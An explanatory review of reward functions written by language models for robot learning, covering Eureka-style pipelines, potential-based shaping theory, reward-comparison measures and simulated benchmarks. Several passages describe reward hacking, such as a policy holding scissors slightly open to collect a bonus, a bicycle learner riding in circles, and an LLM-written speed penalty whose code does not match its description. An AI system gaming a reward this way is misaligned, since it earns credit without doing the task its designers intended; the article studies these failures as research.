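# Do reward functions designed by language models generalise to new tasks, camera input and real robots?

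## What a language-model-written reward is, and four senses in which it could generalise

A reward function is the rule that gives a learning agent a number at each step. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total of these numbers. Engineers have mostly written reward functions for robots by hand, and they find it hard. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% called their own rewards sub-optimal.

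Since 2023, several groups have used large language models to write reward functions. In this procedure, called a reward pipeline, the language model writes the reward as a short program (reward code), a simulated robot trains on it, and the model revises the program using the results. Rewards from Eureka, the best-known pipeline, mostly beat expert-written ones on its benchmark tasks. But Eureka developed and tested those rewards in the same simulator, so this result doesn't show whether they would work on other tasks, with camera images or on a physical robot. The word "generalise" could mean several different things here.

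### Reinforcement learning in brief

In a simple example, a robot arm has to push a block across a table to a marked target. The state is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, including the arm's joint angles and speeds, the block's position and weight, and the friction under it. An observation is what the robot's sensors measure at one moment. It may give the block's position only roughly and omit the friction, a situation known as partial observability. An action is a command to the motors. The policy is the trained controller, usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions.

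Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, set out the standard formalism. At step t the agent is in state Sₜ and takes action Aₜ. The environment returns a reward Rₜ₊₁ and moves to a new state Sₜ₊₁, with probabilities that depend only on Sₜ and Aₜ. These probabilities are the environment's dynamics. The agent's goal is a policy with the highest expected return, which is the discounted sum of future rewards:

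Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps later counts for about 37% as much.

Rewards can be sparse or dense. A sparse reward is given only for completing the task. In a simulated cabinet-opening task, for example, Eureka's success test gives 1 once the cabinet has opened past a fixed point and 0 otherwise. An untrained robot almost never gets that far, so it receives a long run of zeros and has nothing to learn from. A dense reward also gives credit for partial progress, such as moving the hand towards the handle. This speeds up learning, but *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study of reward pipelines, describes a trade-off in which the extra terms can shift the objective away from what the designer meant or lead to reward hacking, where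 the agent earns high reward through behaviour nobody wanted.

### What reward code looks like

A dense reward for the pushing task could be this short:

```
reward = 0.6 * exp(-5 * distance(block, target))
       + 0.3 * exp(-5 * distance(gripper, block))
       - 0.1 * size(action - previous_action)
```

Distances are in metres. Each exponential equals 1 at zero distance and shrinks towards 0 as the distance grows, so the term with the largest weight rewards having the block near its target, and the 0.3 term rewards keeping the gripper near the block. The last line penalises jerky commands. When the block is 30 cm from the target and the gripper is touching it (5 cm from its centre), a steady robot receives about 0.37 per step. When the block is on the target, it receives about 0.83.

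Eureka produced a similarly structured reward for a simulated task in which two robot hands push two blocks to two goals. It adds four exponential terms, each weighted 0.25, for the distances from the block to the left goal, from the block to the right goal, and from each hand to the block. The reward is easier to read than the human-written one, as Ma and colleagues show by printing the two side by side. It is also easy to see that the program takes in only one block's position, so the reward doesn't depend on where the other block is.

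*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that most reward code is a weighted sum of this kind. It suggests that later rounds of revision therefore mainly adjust the weights, which is why they bring less and less improvement.

### How the model writes and revises the reward

Most later systems follow Eureka's procedure, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of model-written programs for the physical world. The language model (GPT-4 in the main experiments) receives a description of the task and an excerpt of the simulator's source code. The excerpt shows which variables exist, such as fingertip positions or an object's rotation, but omits any reward that came with the environment. The model returns 16 independent candidate programs. Some crash, but in every environment Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 ran.

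A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains one policy on each working candidate. A separate task score, also called fitness, measures whether or how well each policy did the job. People have to supply this score in advance. The pipeline keeps the candidate whose policy scored highest and records, as text, the values of every reward term and of the task score at regular points during training. Ma and colleagues call this text reward reflection. When they removed the per-term values, the average normalised score on their nine Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%. The language model receives the winning program, the text and general advice, such as to rescale, rewrite or drop a term whose value hardly moved. It then writes 16 new candidates. Each run has five rounds and each task gets five independent runs, which makes up to 400 candidate rewards per task.

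The search looks for a reward R that maximises F(A_M(R)), where M is the simulated environment, A_M(R) is the policy that the learning algorithm produces in M when it trains on R, and F is the task score. The formula includes only one environment and one learning algorithm, so it does not measure how R performs with others.

Testing the candidates matters because plausible reward programs can produce very different policies. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports one round on a button-pressing task with eight candidates, all of which passed the check for errors. After a million simulated steps each, the best candidate's policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst candidate's 0%.

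Ma and colleagues give an example of a revision for a task in which a simulated hand had to turn an object to a series of target orientations. The first reward had a single term for closeness to the target, and its value soon levelled off while the number of successes kept climbing. The model kept the term and added a penalty, described in its output as discouraging high rotation speeds. In the code, however, the penalty is largest just above the speed threshold and practically vanishes at higher speeds, so a wildly spinning object is barely penalised. The task score still rose, from 9.29 to 10.43 consecutive successes. Each candidate gets only one training run at this stage, so chance may explain the difference. The pipeline would keep the new program either way, because it selects rewards by how well the resulting policies perform, without checking whether each term measures what its name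 suggests.

### Two other ways to get a reward from a model

*Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) gives the language model a narrower job. Engineers define the reward terms beforehand, and the model sets their weights and target values. Each term measures an error, such as the robot's body height h minus a desired height ψ, and the reward is minus the weighted sum of the sizes of these errors. A motion planner, rather than a trained policy, chooses the robot's actions. It simulates a short way ahead to find the sequence of actions with the highest total reward, sends that sequence to the robot, and plans again from the updated state after the next step. The planner therefore uses the reward for as long as the robot moves.

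The other alternative is a visual reward model, a neural network that takes images or video and a text instruction, and outputs a reward or a judgement of success. It doesn't need a list of state variables. Some pipelines combine the two approaches. The language model still writes reward code, but a vision-language model uses frames of a trial to rate how far the robot got, and this rating replaces the task score.

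### Four senses of "generalise"

The pushing task is enough to tell the four claims apart.

- Pipeline generality: the pipeline can write a fresh, working reward for a new task or robot. Someone asks for a drawer to be opened instead of a block pushed, the whole loop runs again, and the new reward trains a policy that opens the drawer.
- Reward reuse: one finished reward function works unchanged in a new setting. The same three lines of code, with the same weights, train a policy to push a heavier block, or to push it with a different arm.
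- Policy transfer: a policy that trained under the reward in simulation works on a physical robot. The real arm pushes the real block to the target.
- Trajectory scoring: the reward function, applied to recorded behaviour, ranks successes above failures. Given recordings of good and bad pushes, it assigns the good ones higher totals.

A benchmark with many tasks usually tests pipeline generality, which tells us little about whether a reward can be reused. The loop starts afresh on every task, so the drawer reward may not share a line with the pushing reward. When a reward is reused, the strength of the evidence depends on what changed. The pushing code takes the target's position as an input, so moving the target leaves the function unchanged and changes the problem only a little. A block that slides differently is a harder test, because the search chose the weights under the old friction.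 In Eureka, Ma and colleagues first trained a simulated hand to turn a pen to random orientations, then continued training with the same reward on a fixed sequence of orientations that made the pen spin. This is a mild case of reuse, because the hand, the pen and the physics stayed the same.

Policy transfer, unlike either of these claims, involves the difference between simulated and real physics. A policy can get an excellent score in simulation by relying on a quirk of the simulator or working the motors harder than the real hardware allows. In *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024), a walking policy from the plain Eureka pipeline covered 0 metres on a real four-legged robot. A successful transfer may result as much from domain randomisation (varying properties such as friction and mass during simulated training) as from the reward, so it doesn't show that the same reward would work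 for another robot.

A reward that trains good pushing can still fail at trajectory scoring, because it can score a failed trial above a successful one. Take two recordings of 100 steps each, with no discounting. In the first, the gripper leans on the block from the start and never moves it, which earns 0.37 per step, or about 37 in total. In the second, the gripper idles half a metre away for 70 steps at 0.16 per step, pushes for ten steps at about 0.5, and then holds the block on the target for 20 steps at 0.83, for a total of about 33. The reward may still train a good policy, because pushing the block to the target promptly and keeping it there earns far more than either recording. Scoring depends on how the reward ranks all behaviour, including clumsy behaviour that a trained policy would never show, while training depends only on which behaviour earns the most.

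Conversely, a sparse reward that gives 1 for a block on the target and 0 otherwise separates these two recordings correctly but may still be useless for training. Some pipelines test the ranking directly. CARD, one of the methods that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares, stores trajectories from earlier rounds and checks whether each new candidate reward ranks the successful ones above the failed ones before training with it. This check uses simulated recordings, with the simulator's own variables as input.

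### Where the reward is computed

During simulated training, the reward program runs inside the simulator and can use any variable the simulator holds. Many of these variables are privileged state, meaning exact quantities that a robot's sensors do not supply. DrEureka, for example, trains a robot hand to turn a cube between its fingers. The reward code uses the cube's position, linear velocity and rotation speed, but the policy receives only the hand's 16 joint angles and their recent history, from which it has to infer what the cube is doing. Two moments with identical policy input can therefore earn different rewards because the cube's position differs.

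Even a simulator's numbers can be wrong. In the same task, the simulation sometimes produced absurdly high rotation speeds, so Ma and colleagues asked for only 0.25 radians per second in the task description.

After training, the robot runs only the policy, not the reward. Noise or delay in the real sensors may well make the policy fail, but it cannot affect the reward. A hardware trial of this type therefore does not test whether the reward would score real behaviour correctly. Ma and colleagues judged their walking policies by speed and distance covered along a 5-metre track, and measured both separately from the reward code.

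In *Eureka*, Ma and colleagues mention that a robot could learn on physical hardware instead of in simulation if its surroundings were fitted with sensors that measure the relevant state, with rewards generated over those measurements. Sensor errors would then enter the objective itself. If the camera places a block 4 cm to the left of where it really is, the pushing reward peaks when the estimated position is on the target and the real block is 4 cm to the right of it. More training then makes the robot miss by 4 cm more consistently. A policy trained in simulation and then run with the same faulty camera might miss by the same distance, but correcting the camera would fix it without retraining because the error is in the policy's input.

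Planning with a reward on a real robot raises the same issue, even though it involves no learning. For their trials on a real arm, Yu and colleagues replaced the simulator's exact object positions with estimates. A detector finds the object in the camera image, a depth measurement gives the matching points in space, and a box is fitted around those points. The planner then uses the box's position as the object's when it plans pushes and grasps.

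The task score needs measuring too. In simulation it usually comes from exact state, and Li and colleagues point out that tests based on that state may use quantities the robot cannot observe. A full revision loop on hardware would need a person, extra sensors or a visual reward model to grade every trial. It would also take time, because a single Eureka run trains up to 80 policies. That takes less than a day in simulation on a machine with eight graphics processors.

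## Theory: which rewards keep their meaning when the dynamics change

A slicker table or a heavier robot changes the dynamics, so the behaviour that earns the most reward under the same reward code may change too. Researchers worked out much of the theory before language models wrote rewards, and identified a class of terms that can be added to a reward without changing the best policy, whatever the dynamics. Typical reward code consists mostly of other terms, and good behaviour in one environment can't show whether those terms will cause trouble in the next.

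### Potential-based shaping

Shaping means adding a term F to a reward R, usually to speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which shaping terms leave the best policy unchanged. They start from a potential Φ, which can be any function that assigns a number to each state, such as how close the gripper is to the block. When action a takes the robot from state s to state s', the shaping term is

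F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The robot gains by moving to a state with a higher potential and loses by moving back. Over a whole episode, the discounted terms add up to

(γΦ(s₀₊₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The potential of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so these terms cancel. This leaves only −Φ(s₀) and a final term, γᵀΦ(s_T), which shrinks to zero as the number of steps T grows. The policy does not affect the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and their ranking does not change. The argument does not use the transition probabilities, so it holds for any friction, mass or motor strength.

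Real training episodes end, however, and the robot's actions affect which state it ends in. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, the other with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99. The remedy is to set the potential to zero in whichever state the episode ends, even if it ends because time ran out. The problem shrinks as episodes get longer. At γ = 0.99, the final state's potential has a weight of 37% after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500.

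A badly chosen potential can slow learning and waste exploration, but it doesn't change the best policy (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several algorithms this kind of shaping affects learning in the same way as changing the initial estimate of how good each action is. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper, describes the ideal potential as the best return achievable from each state. That return depends on the dynamics, so a potential fitted to one simulator may help less in another, though it won't make the wrong behaviour optimal.

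Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. As Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) state it in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, for any added term that is not potential-based, there is some base reward and some dynamics under which none of the original best policies is still best. This shows only that such dynamics exist, and real robots might never meet them. But the failure does happen in practice. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a learner riding a bicycle earned reward for driving towards a goal and lost nothing for driving away. It rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. A potential-based term would have cancelled the reward for driving towards the goal when the learner drove away again.

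### A contact bonus on a slicker table

A change in friction can have the same effect. In a small example, a robot touching an object can either wait or push. Waiting earns a contact bonus of 0.5 per step. Pushing ends the episode and earns 10 with probability p and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.9, so waiting forever is worth 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 5.

On the original table a push succeeds with p = 0.9 and is worth 9, so the robot pushes. On a slicker table p falls to 0.4 and a push is worth only 4, so the best policy is to wait for ever, even though pushing is still the only way to do the task. Waiting for a while and then pushing doesn't help, because its value always lies between the values of pushing at once and waiting for ever.

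A potential-based term could replace the bonus, with Φ = 5 in contact and Φ = 0 elsewhere, including after the episode ends. Each step of waiting then earns 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5, which adds up to −5. A push loses the potential of 5 and is worth 10p − 5.

| Reward | Push, p = 0.9 | Wait, p = 0.9 | Push, p = 0.4 | Wait, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 9 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| With 0.5 per step for contact | 9 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
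| With potential-based contact term | 4 | −5 | −1 | −5 |

In the last row, pushing leads by 10p, the same margin as without shaping, so it is best on both tables. The shaping term still guides the robot to the object, because making contact from a distance earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

A smaller bonus reduces the problem but does not remove it. In this example, a bonus of b per step makes waiting worth 10b, so the robot waits whenever p is below b. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the bonus of 0.5 makes waiting worth 50, and the robot would wait even if every push succeeded. So a weight that works in one training set-up can fail in another with the same physics.

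### What behaviour in one environment reveals about a reward

On the original table, the rewards with and without the contact bonus lead to the same behaviour. A pipeline that evaluates rewards by their policies' behaviour there can't identify which one will still produce the intended behaviour when the table changes. Gleave and colleagues illustrate the general problem with three outcomes. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The robot goes to A under either ranking, but if A later becomes unreachable, this reward leads it to C, the outcome the user likes least.

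Research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, shows how large this ambiguity is. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) considers an expert who chooses better actions more often but tries every action sometimes. This is the most informative kind of behaviour, because the frequencies show how much better one action is than another. With n states and k actions, a reward that depends on state and action consists of nk numbers. The expert's policy gives n(k − 1) constraints on them, which leaves n free choices. With 16 states and 4 actions, the reward has 64 unknown numbers and the policy gives 48 constraints, so 16 choices remain free even if the observer knows the policy perfectly.

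Rewards can also depend on what an action leads to, which adds ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) lists the changes to a reward that leave various kinds of evidence unaffected. One such change moves reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the action's average reward the same. Suppose a successful push earns 8 and a failed one earns 18. With p = 0.9 the average is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 18 = 9, the same as when success earns 10 and failure earns 0, so no behaviour on the original table could distinguish the two rewards. On the slicker table, however, the altered reward makes a push worth 14 instead of 4. It would also fail at trajectory scoring on either table, because it ranks a failed push above a successful one.

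Skalse and colleagues prove that if the observer knows a reward only up to such changes, then wherever an action's transition probabilities change, its average reward under the new dynamics could be anything. If they change for every action in every state, any policy could be the best one. They give training in simulation for use on a real robot as an example. The result requires rewards that depend on the outcome of an action, such as a success bonus, and it describes the worst case. A language model is unlikely to write a reward of 18 for failure, because the task description makes clear what success means. That information is needed to rule out such rewards, since the behavioural evidence can't rule them out.

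Cao and colleagues prove that an expert's policies in two environments with the same reward determine that reward up to a constant, provided the environments differ enough. Two different discount factors can also be enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact test for whether two environments differ enough, based on the rank of a matrix built from their dynamics. A reward-design pipeline could get some of the same benefit by training on every candidate reward at two levels of friction instead of one.

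### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to recover rewards that still work when the dynamics change. Their method, AIRL, trains a classifier to tell an expert's behaviour from a learner's, and extracts a reward from the classifier. Without restrictions, the extracted reward can encode which action the expert would take in each state, and those actions may no longer be right when the dynamics change.

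The theorem that potential-based shaping is safe under any dynamics applies when the shaping term uses the state the robot actually reached. Fu and colleagues' counterexample does not contradict it, because their reward, r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s), uses T(s, a), the state that action a led to in training. On a new table, the action leads to a different state, but the formula still gives credit for reaching the old one.

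Their remedy is to make the learned reward depend only on the current state. They prove that this reward equals the true one up to a constant, and so has the same best policies under all dynamics, if three conditions hold. The true reward must also depend only on the state, the learned reward must reproduce the expert's relative preferences among actions, and any two states must be connected by a chain in which each consecutive pair shares a predecessor.

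A reward term that depends only on the state can still fail when the dynamics change. The contact bonus is such a term, and it fails on the slicker table. The theorem covers a reward that matches an expert's preferences throughout, which is a far stronger condition than leading to the right action on one table.

The experiments on changed dynamics gave mixed results. Fu and colleagues learned a reward from a simulated four-legged ant, then shrank and disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy on the same reward. With the state-only reward, the new policy scored 130.3 on average over five runs, and the ant learned to crawl with its hind legs. Training on the true reward gave 315.5, and a policy carried over unchanged from the intact ant scored −58.8. In a maze with a relocated wall, state-only AIRL produced the only learned reward that consistently got the agent to the goal.

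Gleave and colleagues later used the same kind of maze and got a much worse result. Policies trained from scratch on a state-only AIRL reward averaged −27.3 in the original maze and −22.7 in the altered one, compared with −5.19 and −6.59 for policies trained on the true reward. The policy trained alongside the AIRL reward did well in the original maze, at −5.43. They suggest that the learned reward was reasonable along the paths that policy took but not along those a new learner would try. So making a reward state-only does not guarantee that it will transfer if it was learned badly.

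### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

Gleave and colleagues introduced a way to compare two reward functions without training a policy on either. Their measure, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance, first removes any potential-based shaping from each reward:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

Here S and S' are states and A is an action, all drawn at random and independently of one another, and E is the average over those draws. If shaping raises Φ(s), it lowers the reward for the move out of s, but it lowers the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, and the formula subtracts that average. The potential of s' cancels in a similar way. The second step takes a sample of transitions and computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards:

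D(R₁, R₂) = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. By design, it does not change when a reward is modified by potential-based shaping, multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant. A sparse reward and a dense one can therefore be at distance 0 even if only the dense one is useful for training.

EPIC can detect differences between rewards that don't affect behaviour in one environment. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards on a 3-by-3 grid that have the same best policy when every move works as intended. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy under one of them takes a detour with a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, whether or not the grid is slippery.

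Gleave and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much return is lost by training on one reward and judging by the other, even in an environment with different dynamics. The limit is

16 K ‖R₁‖ D(R₁, R₂) / (1 − γ)

where ‖R₁‖ is the overall size of the first reward and K measures how well the sampled transitions cover those that the two best policies make. As the distance goes to zero, so does the loss. At realistic distances the limit may be too loose to be useful. With 16 states, 4 actions and uniform sampling, K can be as high as 1,024, and at γ = 0.9 the number multiplying ‖R₁‖ and the distance is then 163,840.

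The measured distance between two rewards can depend heavily on which transitions are sampled. Gleave and colleagues tested this with a reward called Mirage, which is identical to the true maze reward except near one spot behind the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from random movement, 0.00005 on an expert's transitions and 0.397 on a mixture of both. It was indistinguishable from the true reward on the expert's transitions because the expert never goes near that spot. A policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4, compared with −5.19 for one trained on the true reward.

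Later papers found further problems with EPIC. Its first step pairs states at random, so it evaluates rewards on moves that could never happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward gives inaccurate values for such moves because they were absent from its training data. Reward code also returns values for impossible moves, though nobody chose those values with such moves in mind. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure built like EPIC is sound, meaning that a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the range of returns possible in the environment. Such a measure can rate two opposite rewards as almost identical if they share a large component that averages out to zero under the actual dynamics.

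*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* applies EPIC to rewards written by language models. It compares the best reward from each round of four pipelines with the environment's original reward, over ten seeds. On ten Meta-World manipulation tasks, rewards from Eureka and two other pipelines were at a distance of about 0.2 from the original, those from the fourth were at about 0.3, and random rewards were at 0.65. Revision didn't bring the rewards closer to the original. Across 40 combinations of pipeline and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten. The distance also didn't predict how well the policies performed (rank correlation −0.08).

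These numbers suggest that language models write rewards that resemble an engineer's, and that the search then improves training by other means. They are weaker evidence about changed dynamics, because the sampled transitions came from competent policies, the kind of sample on which Mirage was undetectable. The environment's own reward may also be wrong, since it is another dense reward written by hand.

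### Typical reward code, term by term

None of the three terms in the previous section's pushing reward is potential-based. Whether that matters depends on what each term is for.

The term that rewards having the block near the target describes the task, so it is supposed to affect the best policy. It also gives partial credit, about 0.13 per step for a block that stays 30 cm from its target. The gripper term is only meant to help learning, and it works like the contact bonus. It does less harm here than in the example, because the gripper can stay close to the block during and after a push and keep the bonus. It does more harm when attempting the task risks losing the bonus. Suppose a push either leaves the block on the target for good or knocks it out of reach, where the reward is near zero. Leaning on the block earns 0.37 per step and success earns 0.83. If the push takes almost no time,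 it earns more than leaning only when it succeeds more than about 44% of the time. Without the gripper term the threshold is about 22%, and with a sparse success reward there is no threshold.

A pipeline could convert such a term easily. If g(s) is the gripper term, the program stores its previous value, adds γg(s') − g(s) to the reward instead of g(s), and counts g as zero when the episode stops. This would also help with trajectory scoring. The original code gave about 37 to the recording of a gripper leaning on a stationary block and about 33 to the successful one. With only the gripper term converted, the totals are about 13 and 24, so the successful recording scores higher.

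Contact and posture bonuses are the most vulnerable to a change in dynamics, because the robot can keep collecting them for as long as it holds the contact or posture. *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated task in which two hands have to open a pair of scissors. A language model included a reward for the scissors being open, and the policy held them slightly open and collected the reward without completing the task. The bonus failed even in the simulator it was written for, but it might have caused no problem there if the scissors had been easier to open fully.

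Constant bonuses, such as a reward for every step that a walking robot stays upright, can cause a similar problem. Adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change which behaviour is best if episodes never end. But if some actions end the episode, the bonus also rewards the robot for avoiding those actions. In the pushing example, a reward of 0.5 for every step before the episode ends would have almost the same effect as a reward of 0.5 for contact.

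A reward for speed towards a goal, counted as negative when the robot moves away, is nearly potential-based, because it measures the change in distance from one step to the next. It isn't exactly potential-based because using Φ(s') − Φ(s) without the discount factor adds an extra (1 − γ)Φ(s') per step, a small bonus for staying in a high-potential state. If the reward counts only positive speed, as in the bicycle example, a robot can collect it by moving back and forth. Terms with a fixed threshold, such as a penalty above a certain rotation speed, are tuned to one simulator if the safe or useful speed depends on friction, mass or motor strength.

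Theorems about the best policy don't guarantee that a learning algorithm will find it, so even a velocity term that is nearly potential-based can be bad for training. Yang and colleagues report that training collapsed when a reward function written by a language model included the upward speed of a pot that two hands had to lift, which they attribute to the rapidly fluctuating signal.

Designers use penalties on effort or jerky commands to change the best policy, because they want smooth motion. The weights on these penalties set the trade-off between smoothness and success, and weights that are right in one simulator may be wrong elsewhere. If a heavier block needs much larger commands, a penalty that used to remove jitter may make staying still the best policy. The reward code is safe to reuse only if the designer would accept the same trade-off on the new robot.

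### When the policy is frozen after training

A good reply to all this is that most pipelines freeze the policy after training and judge it by the task score, not the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* traces this separation of reward from task score to Singh and colleagues in 2009. On this view, the reward only has to produce a policy that does the task, even if it doesn't describe the task correctly under all dynamics.

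The pushing example supports the reply. A robot trained with the contact bonus at p = 0.9 learns to push. If its policy is then frozen and used on the slicker table, the robot keeps pushing and succeeds 40% of the time, the highest rate any policy can achieve there. The flaw in the reward has no effect because the frozen policy doesn't use the reward. Policy transfer can therefore succeed with a reward that would fail at reward reuse.

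The reply doesn't cover cases where the reward is still used after the first round of training. If the robot keeps training on the slick table, the contact bonus will gradually lead the robot to wait. A planner like the one Yu and colleagues used would wait from the start if it looked far enough ahead, because it uses the reward to choose actions as the robot moves. Using the reward to grade recordings causes the same problem, since a long wait would score higher than a quick success.

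Domain randomisation is an intermediate case because it ends with a frozen policy, but the reward has to work across a range of dynamics during training. Suppose p varies evenly between 0.1 and 0.7 and the robot can't tell which table it is on. A push is then worth 4 on average and waiting is worth 5, so the policy waits everywhere, even on tables where 70% of pushes would succeed. If the pipeline scored candidate rewards across that same range of tables, and only then, the task score would immediately show that the policy never completes the task, and the pipeline could try another reward. If it chose its reward at p = 0.9 and added randomisation afterwards, it would already have chosen the contact bonus.

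## Benchmarks across many simulated tasks and robot bodies

Most evidence about rewards written by language models comes from simulated benchmarks with many tasks, which help show whether one pipeline works across different tasks. In the first studies, generated rewards usually did at least as well as engineers' rewards for the same tasks. Later work has examined more closely what people supplied to the pipelines and which behaviour the task scores counted as success.

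### The first results, from 2023

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten different robots in the Isaac Gym simulator. Nine of the tasks come with the simulator and range from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. The other 20 come from a benchmark called Dexterity and require a pair of robot hands to do things such as throw an object from one hand to the other or take the cap off a pen. Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed expert-written rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised gain of 52%.

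The 83% is 24 tasks out of 29: all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks. It includes tasks on which Eureka's reward only equalled the expert's. The 52% comes from averaging this ratio over the tasks:

(Eureka − sparse) / |expert − sparse|

Each word stands for the task score of policies trained on that reward, so a ratio of 1 means that Eureka did as well as the expert. The ratio can be large when the expert's reward barely improves on the sparse one. If policies succeed 50% of the time with the sparse reward, 52% with the expert's and 56% with Eureka's, the ratio is 3, although Eureka is only four percentage points ahead of the expert. To limit the effect of outliers, Ma and colleagues clipped each task's ratio to between 0 and 3 before averaging. An average of 1.52 could therefore come from ratios of 3 on seven or eight tasks and 1 on all the rest.

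The comparison favoured each side in a different way. Eureka's rewards had to work with training settings that suited the expert rewards. But Eureka tried up to 400 programs per task and kept the one that did best on the same score used in the final comparison, while the expert rewards got no such search. In a separate experiment on some of the Dexterity tasks, Ma and colleagues started the search from the expert's reward, and the result beat both the expert's reward and Eureka's usual one on every task they tried. So the expert rewards had room for improvement, and part of the 52% may reflect the amount of searching.

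The range of robots is probably better evidence that the pipeline is general than the averages are. Eureka's prompts contain no advice about any particular task or robot. Ma and colleagues also ran it on a humanoid in a different simulator, MuJoCo, changing only a tip about code formatting. The language model had to pick out the relevant quantities from a commented list of 376 numbers, and the resulting policy ran at 7.68, against 5.92 for the official reward. They also tested a pipeline, adapted from Yu and colleagues' method, that could use only a menu of ready-made reward terms. It did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole but far worse on complex ones.

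*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested a pipeline without a search. GPT-4 wrote one reward program and corrected it until it ran without errors, and a robot then trained on it. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks from the ManiSkill2 and Meta-World benchmarks, the policies matched or beat those trained on expert-written rewards in success rate and learning speed. Xie and colleagues had tuned the training settings to the expert rewards. Because the pipeline did not select rewards by task score, it tests the quality of a language model's first draft more directly than a search does.

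On four tasks the generated reward did better than the expert's in either learning speed or success rate. One of the better results came on a door-opening task, which was easier to learn because the generated reward left out the expert's final stage for holding the door steady. This is an improvement only if the door doesn't need to stay still.

Xie and colleagues also had GPT-4 write rewards for six new movements, such as a front flip for a one-legged hopper. Success rates ranged from 94% to 100% over 100 trials per movement, but the researchers judged success themselves from videos because no expert reward or automatic score existed for these movements. When the instruction was to make a four-legged robot lie down, the first reward left its torso upside down. After a one-sentence correction from the user, the pipeline wrote a reward that fixed the problem.

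### What people supplied

Both pipelines received more than a task description. Eureka also had its code excerpt and task score. Text2Reward had a hand-written summary of the environment as Python classes, descriptions of useful functions and, in one version of the experiment, an expert's reward for a related task. Both pipelines produced code that reads exact quantities from the simulator.

The task score may be the hardest of these inputs to supply. Benchmark tasks already have one, often a simple test such as whether the object is within 3 cm of its goal. For a new task, someone has to write the score, and it can conflict with the instruction. For a Dexterity task named DoorCloseInward, Eureka received the official description as its instruction, which asks for a closed door to be opened. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of failed episodes from OpenRUA, a robot-programming system. In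 about a quarter of them, the success test contradicted the instruction or included a condition that the instruction didn't mention.

Some later pipelines don't need a hand-written score. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes LEARN-Opt, a system in which language models read a plain-text description of the robot and its goal, write their own performance measures and use them to rank candidate rewards. It doesn't need simulator code either. Cardenoso and Caarls report results comparable to Eureka's or better. They also found that the average candidate reward fails, so the pipeline has to run several times to find a good one. Results for the best reward found, such as Eureka's headline figures, can therefore be much better than those from a single attempt.

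*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses video instead of the score as feedback for revising rewards. In its pipeline, RDA, a vision-language model (GPT-5) splits the instruction into subtasks, then uses videos of each trained policy to rate how well it completes every subtask and explain what went wrong. The model then revises both the subtasks and the reward code. Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka on 12 table-top tasks from ManiSkill and four humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench, using the same language model, instructions and amount of training for both. They measured the success rate and how closely the behaviour followed the instruction, which another vision-language model, GPT-4.1, rated from videos on a scale from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest).

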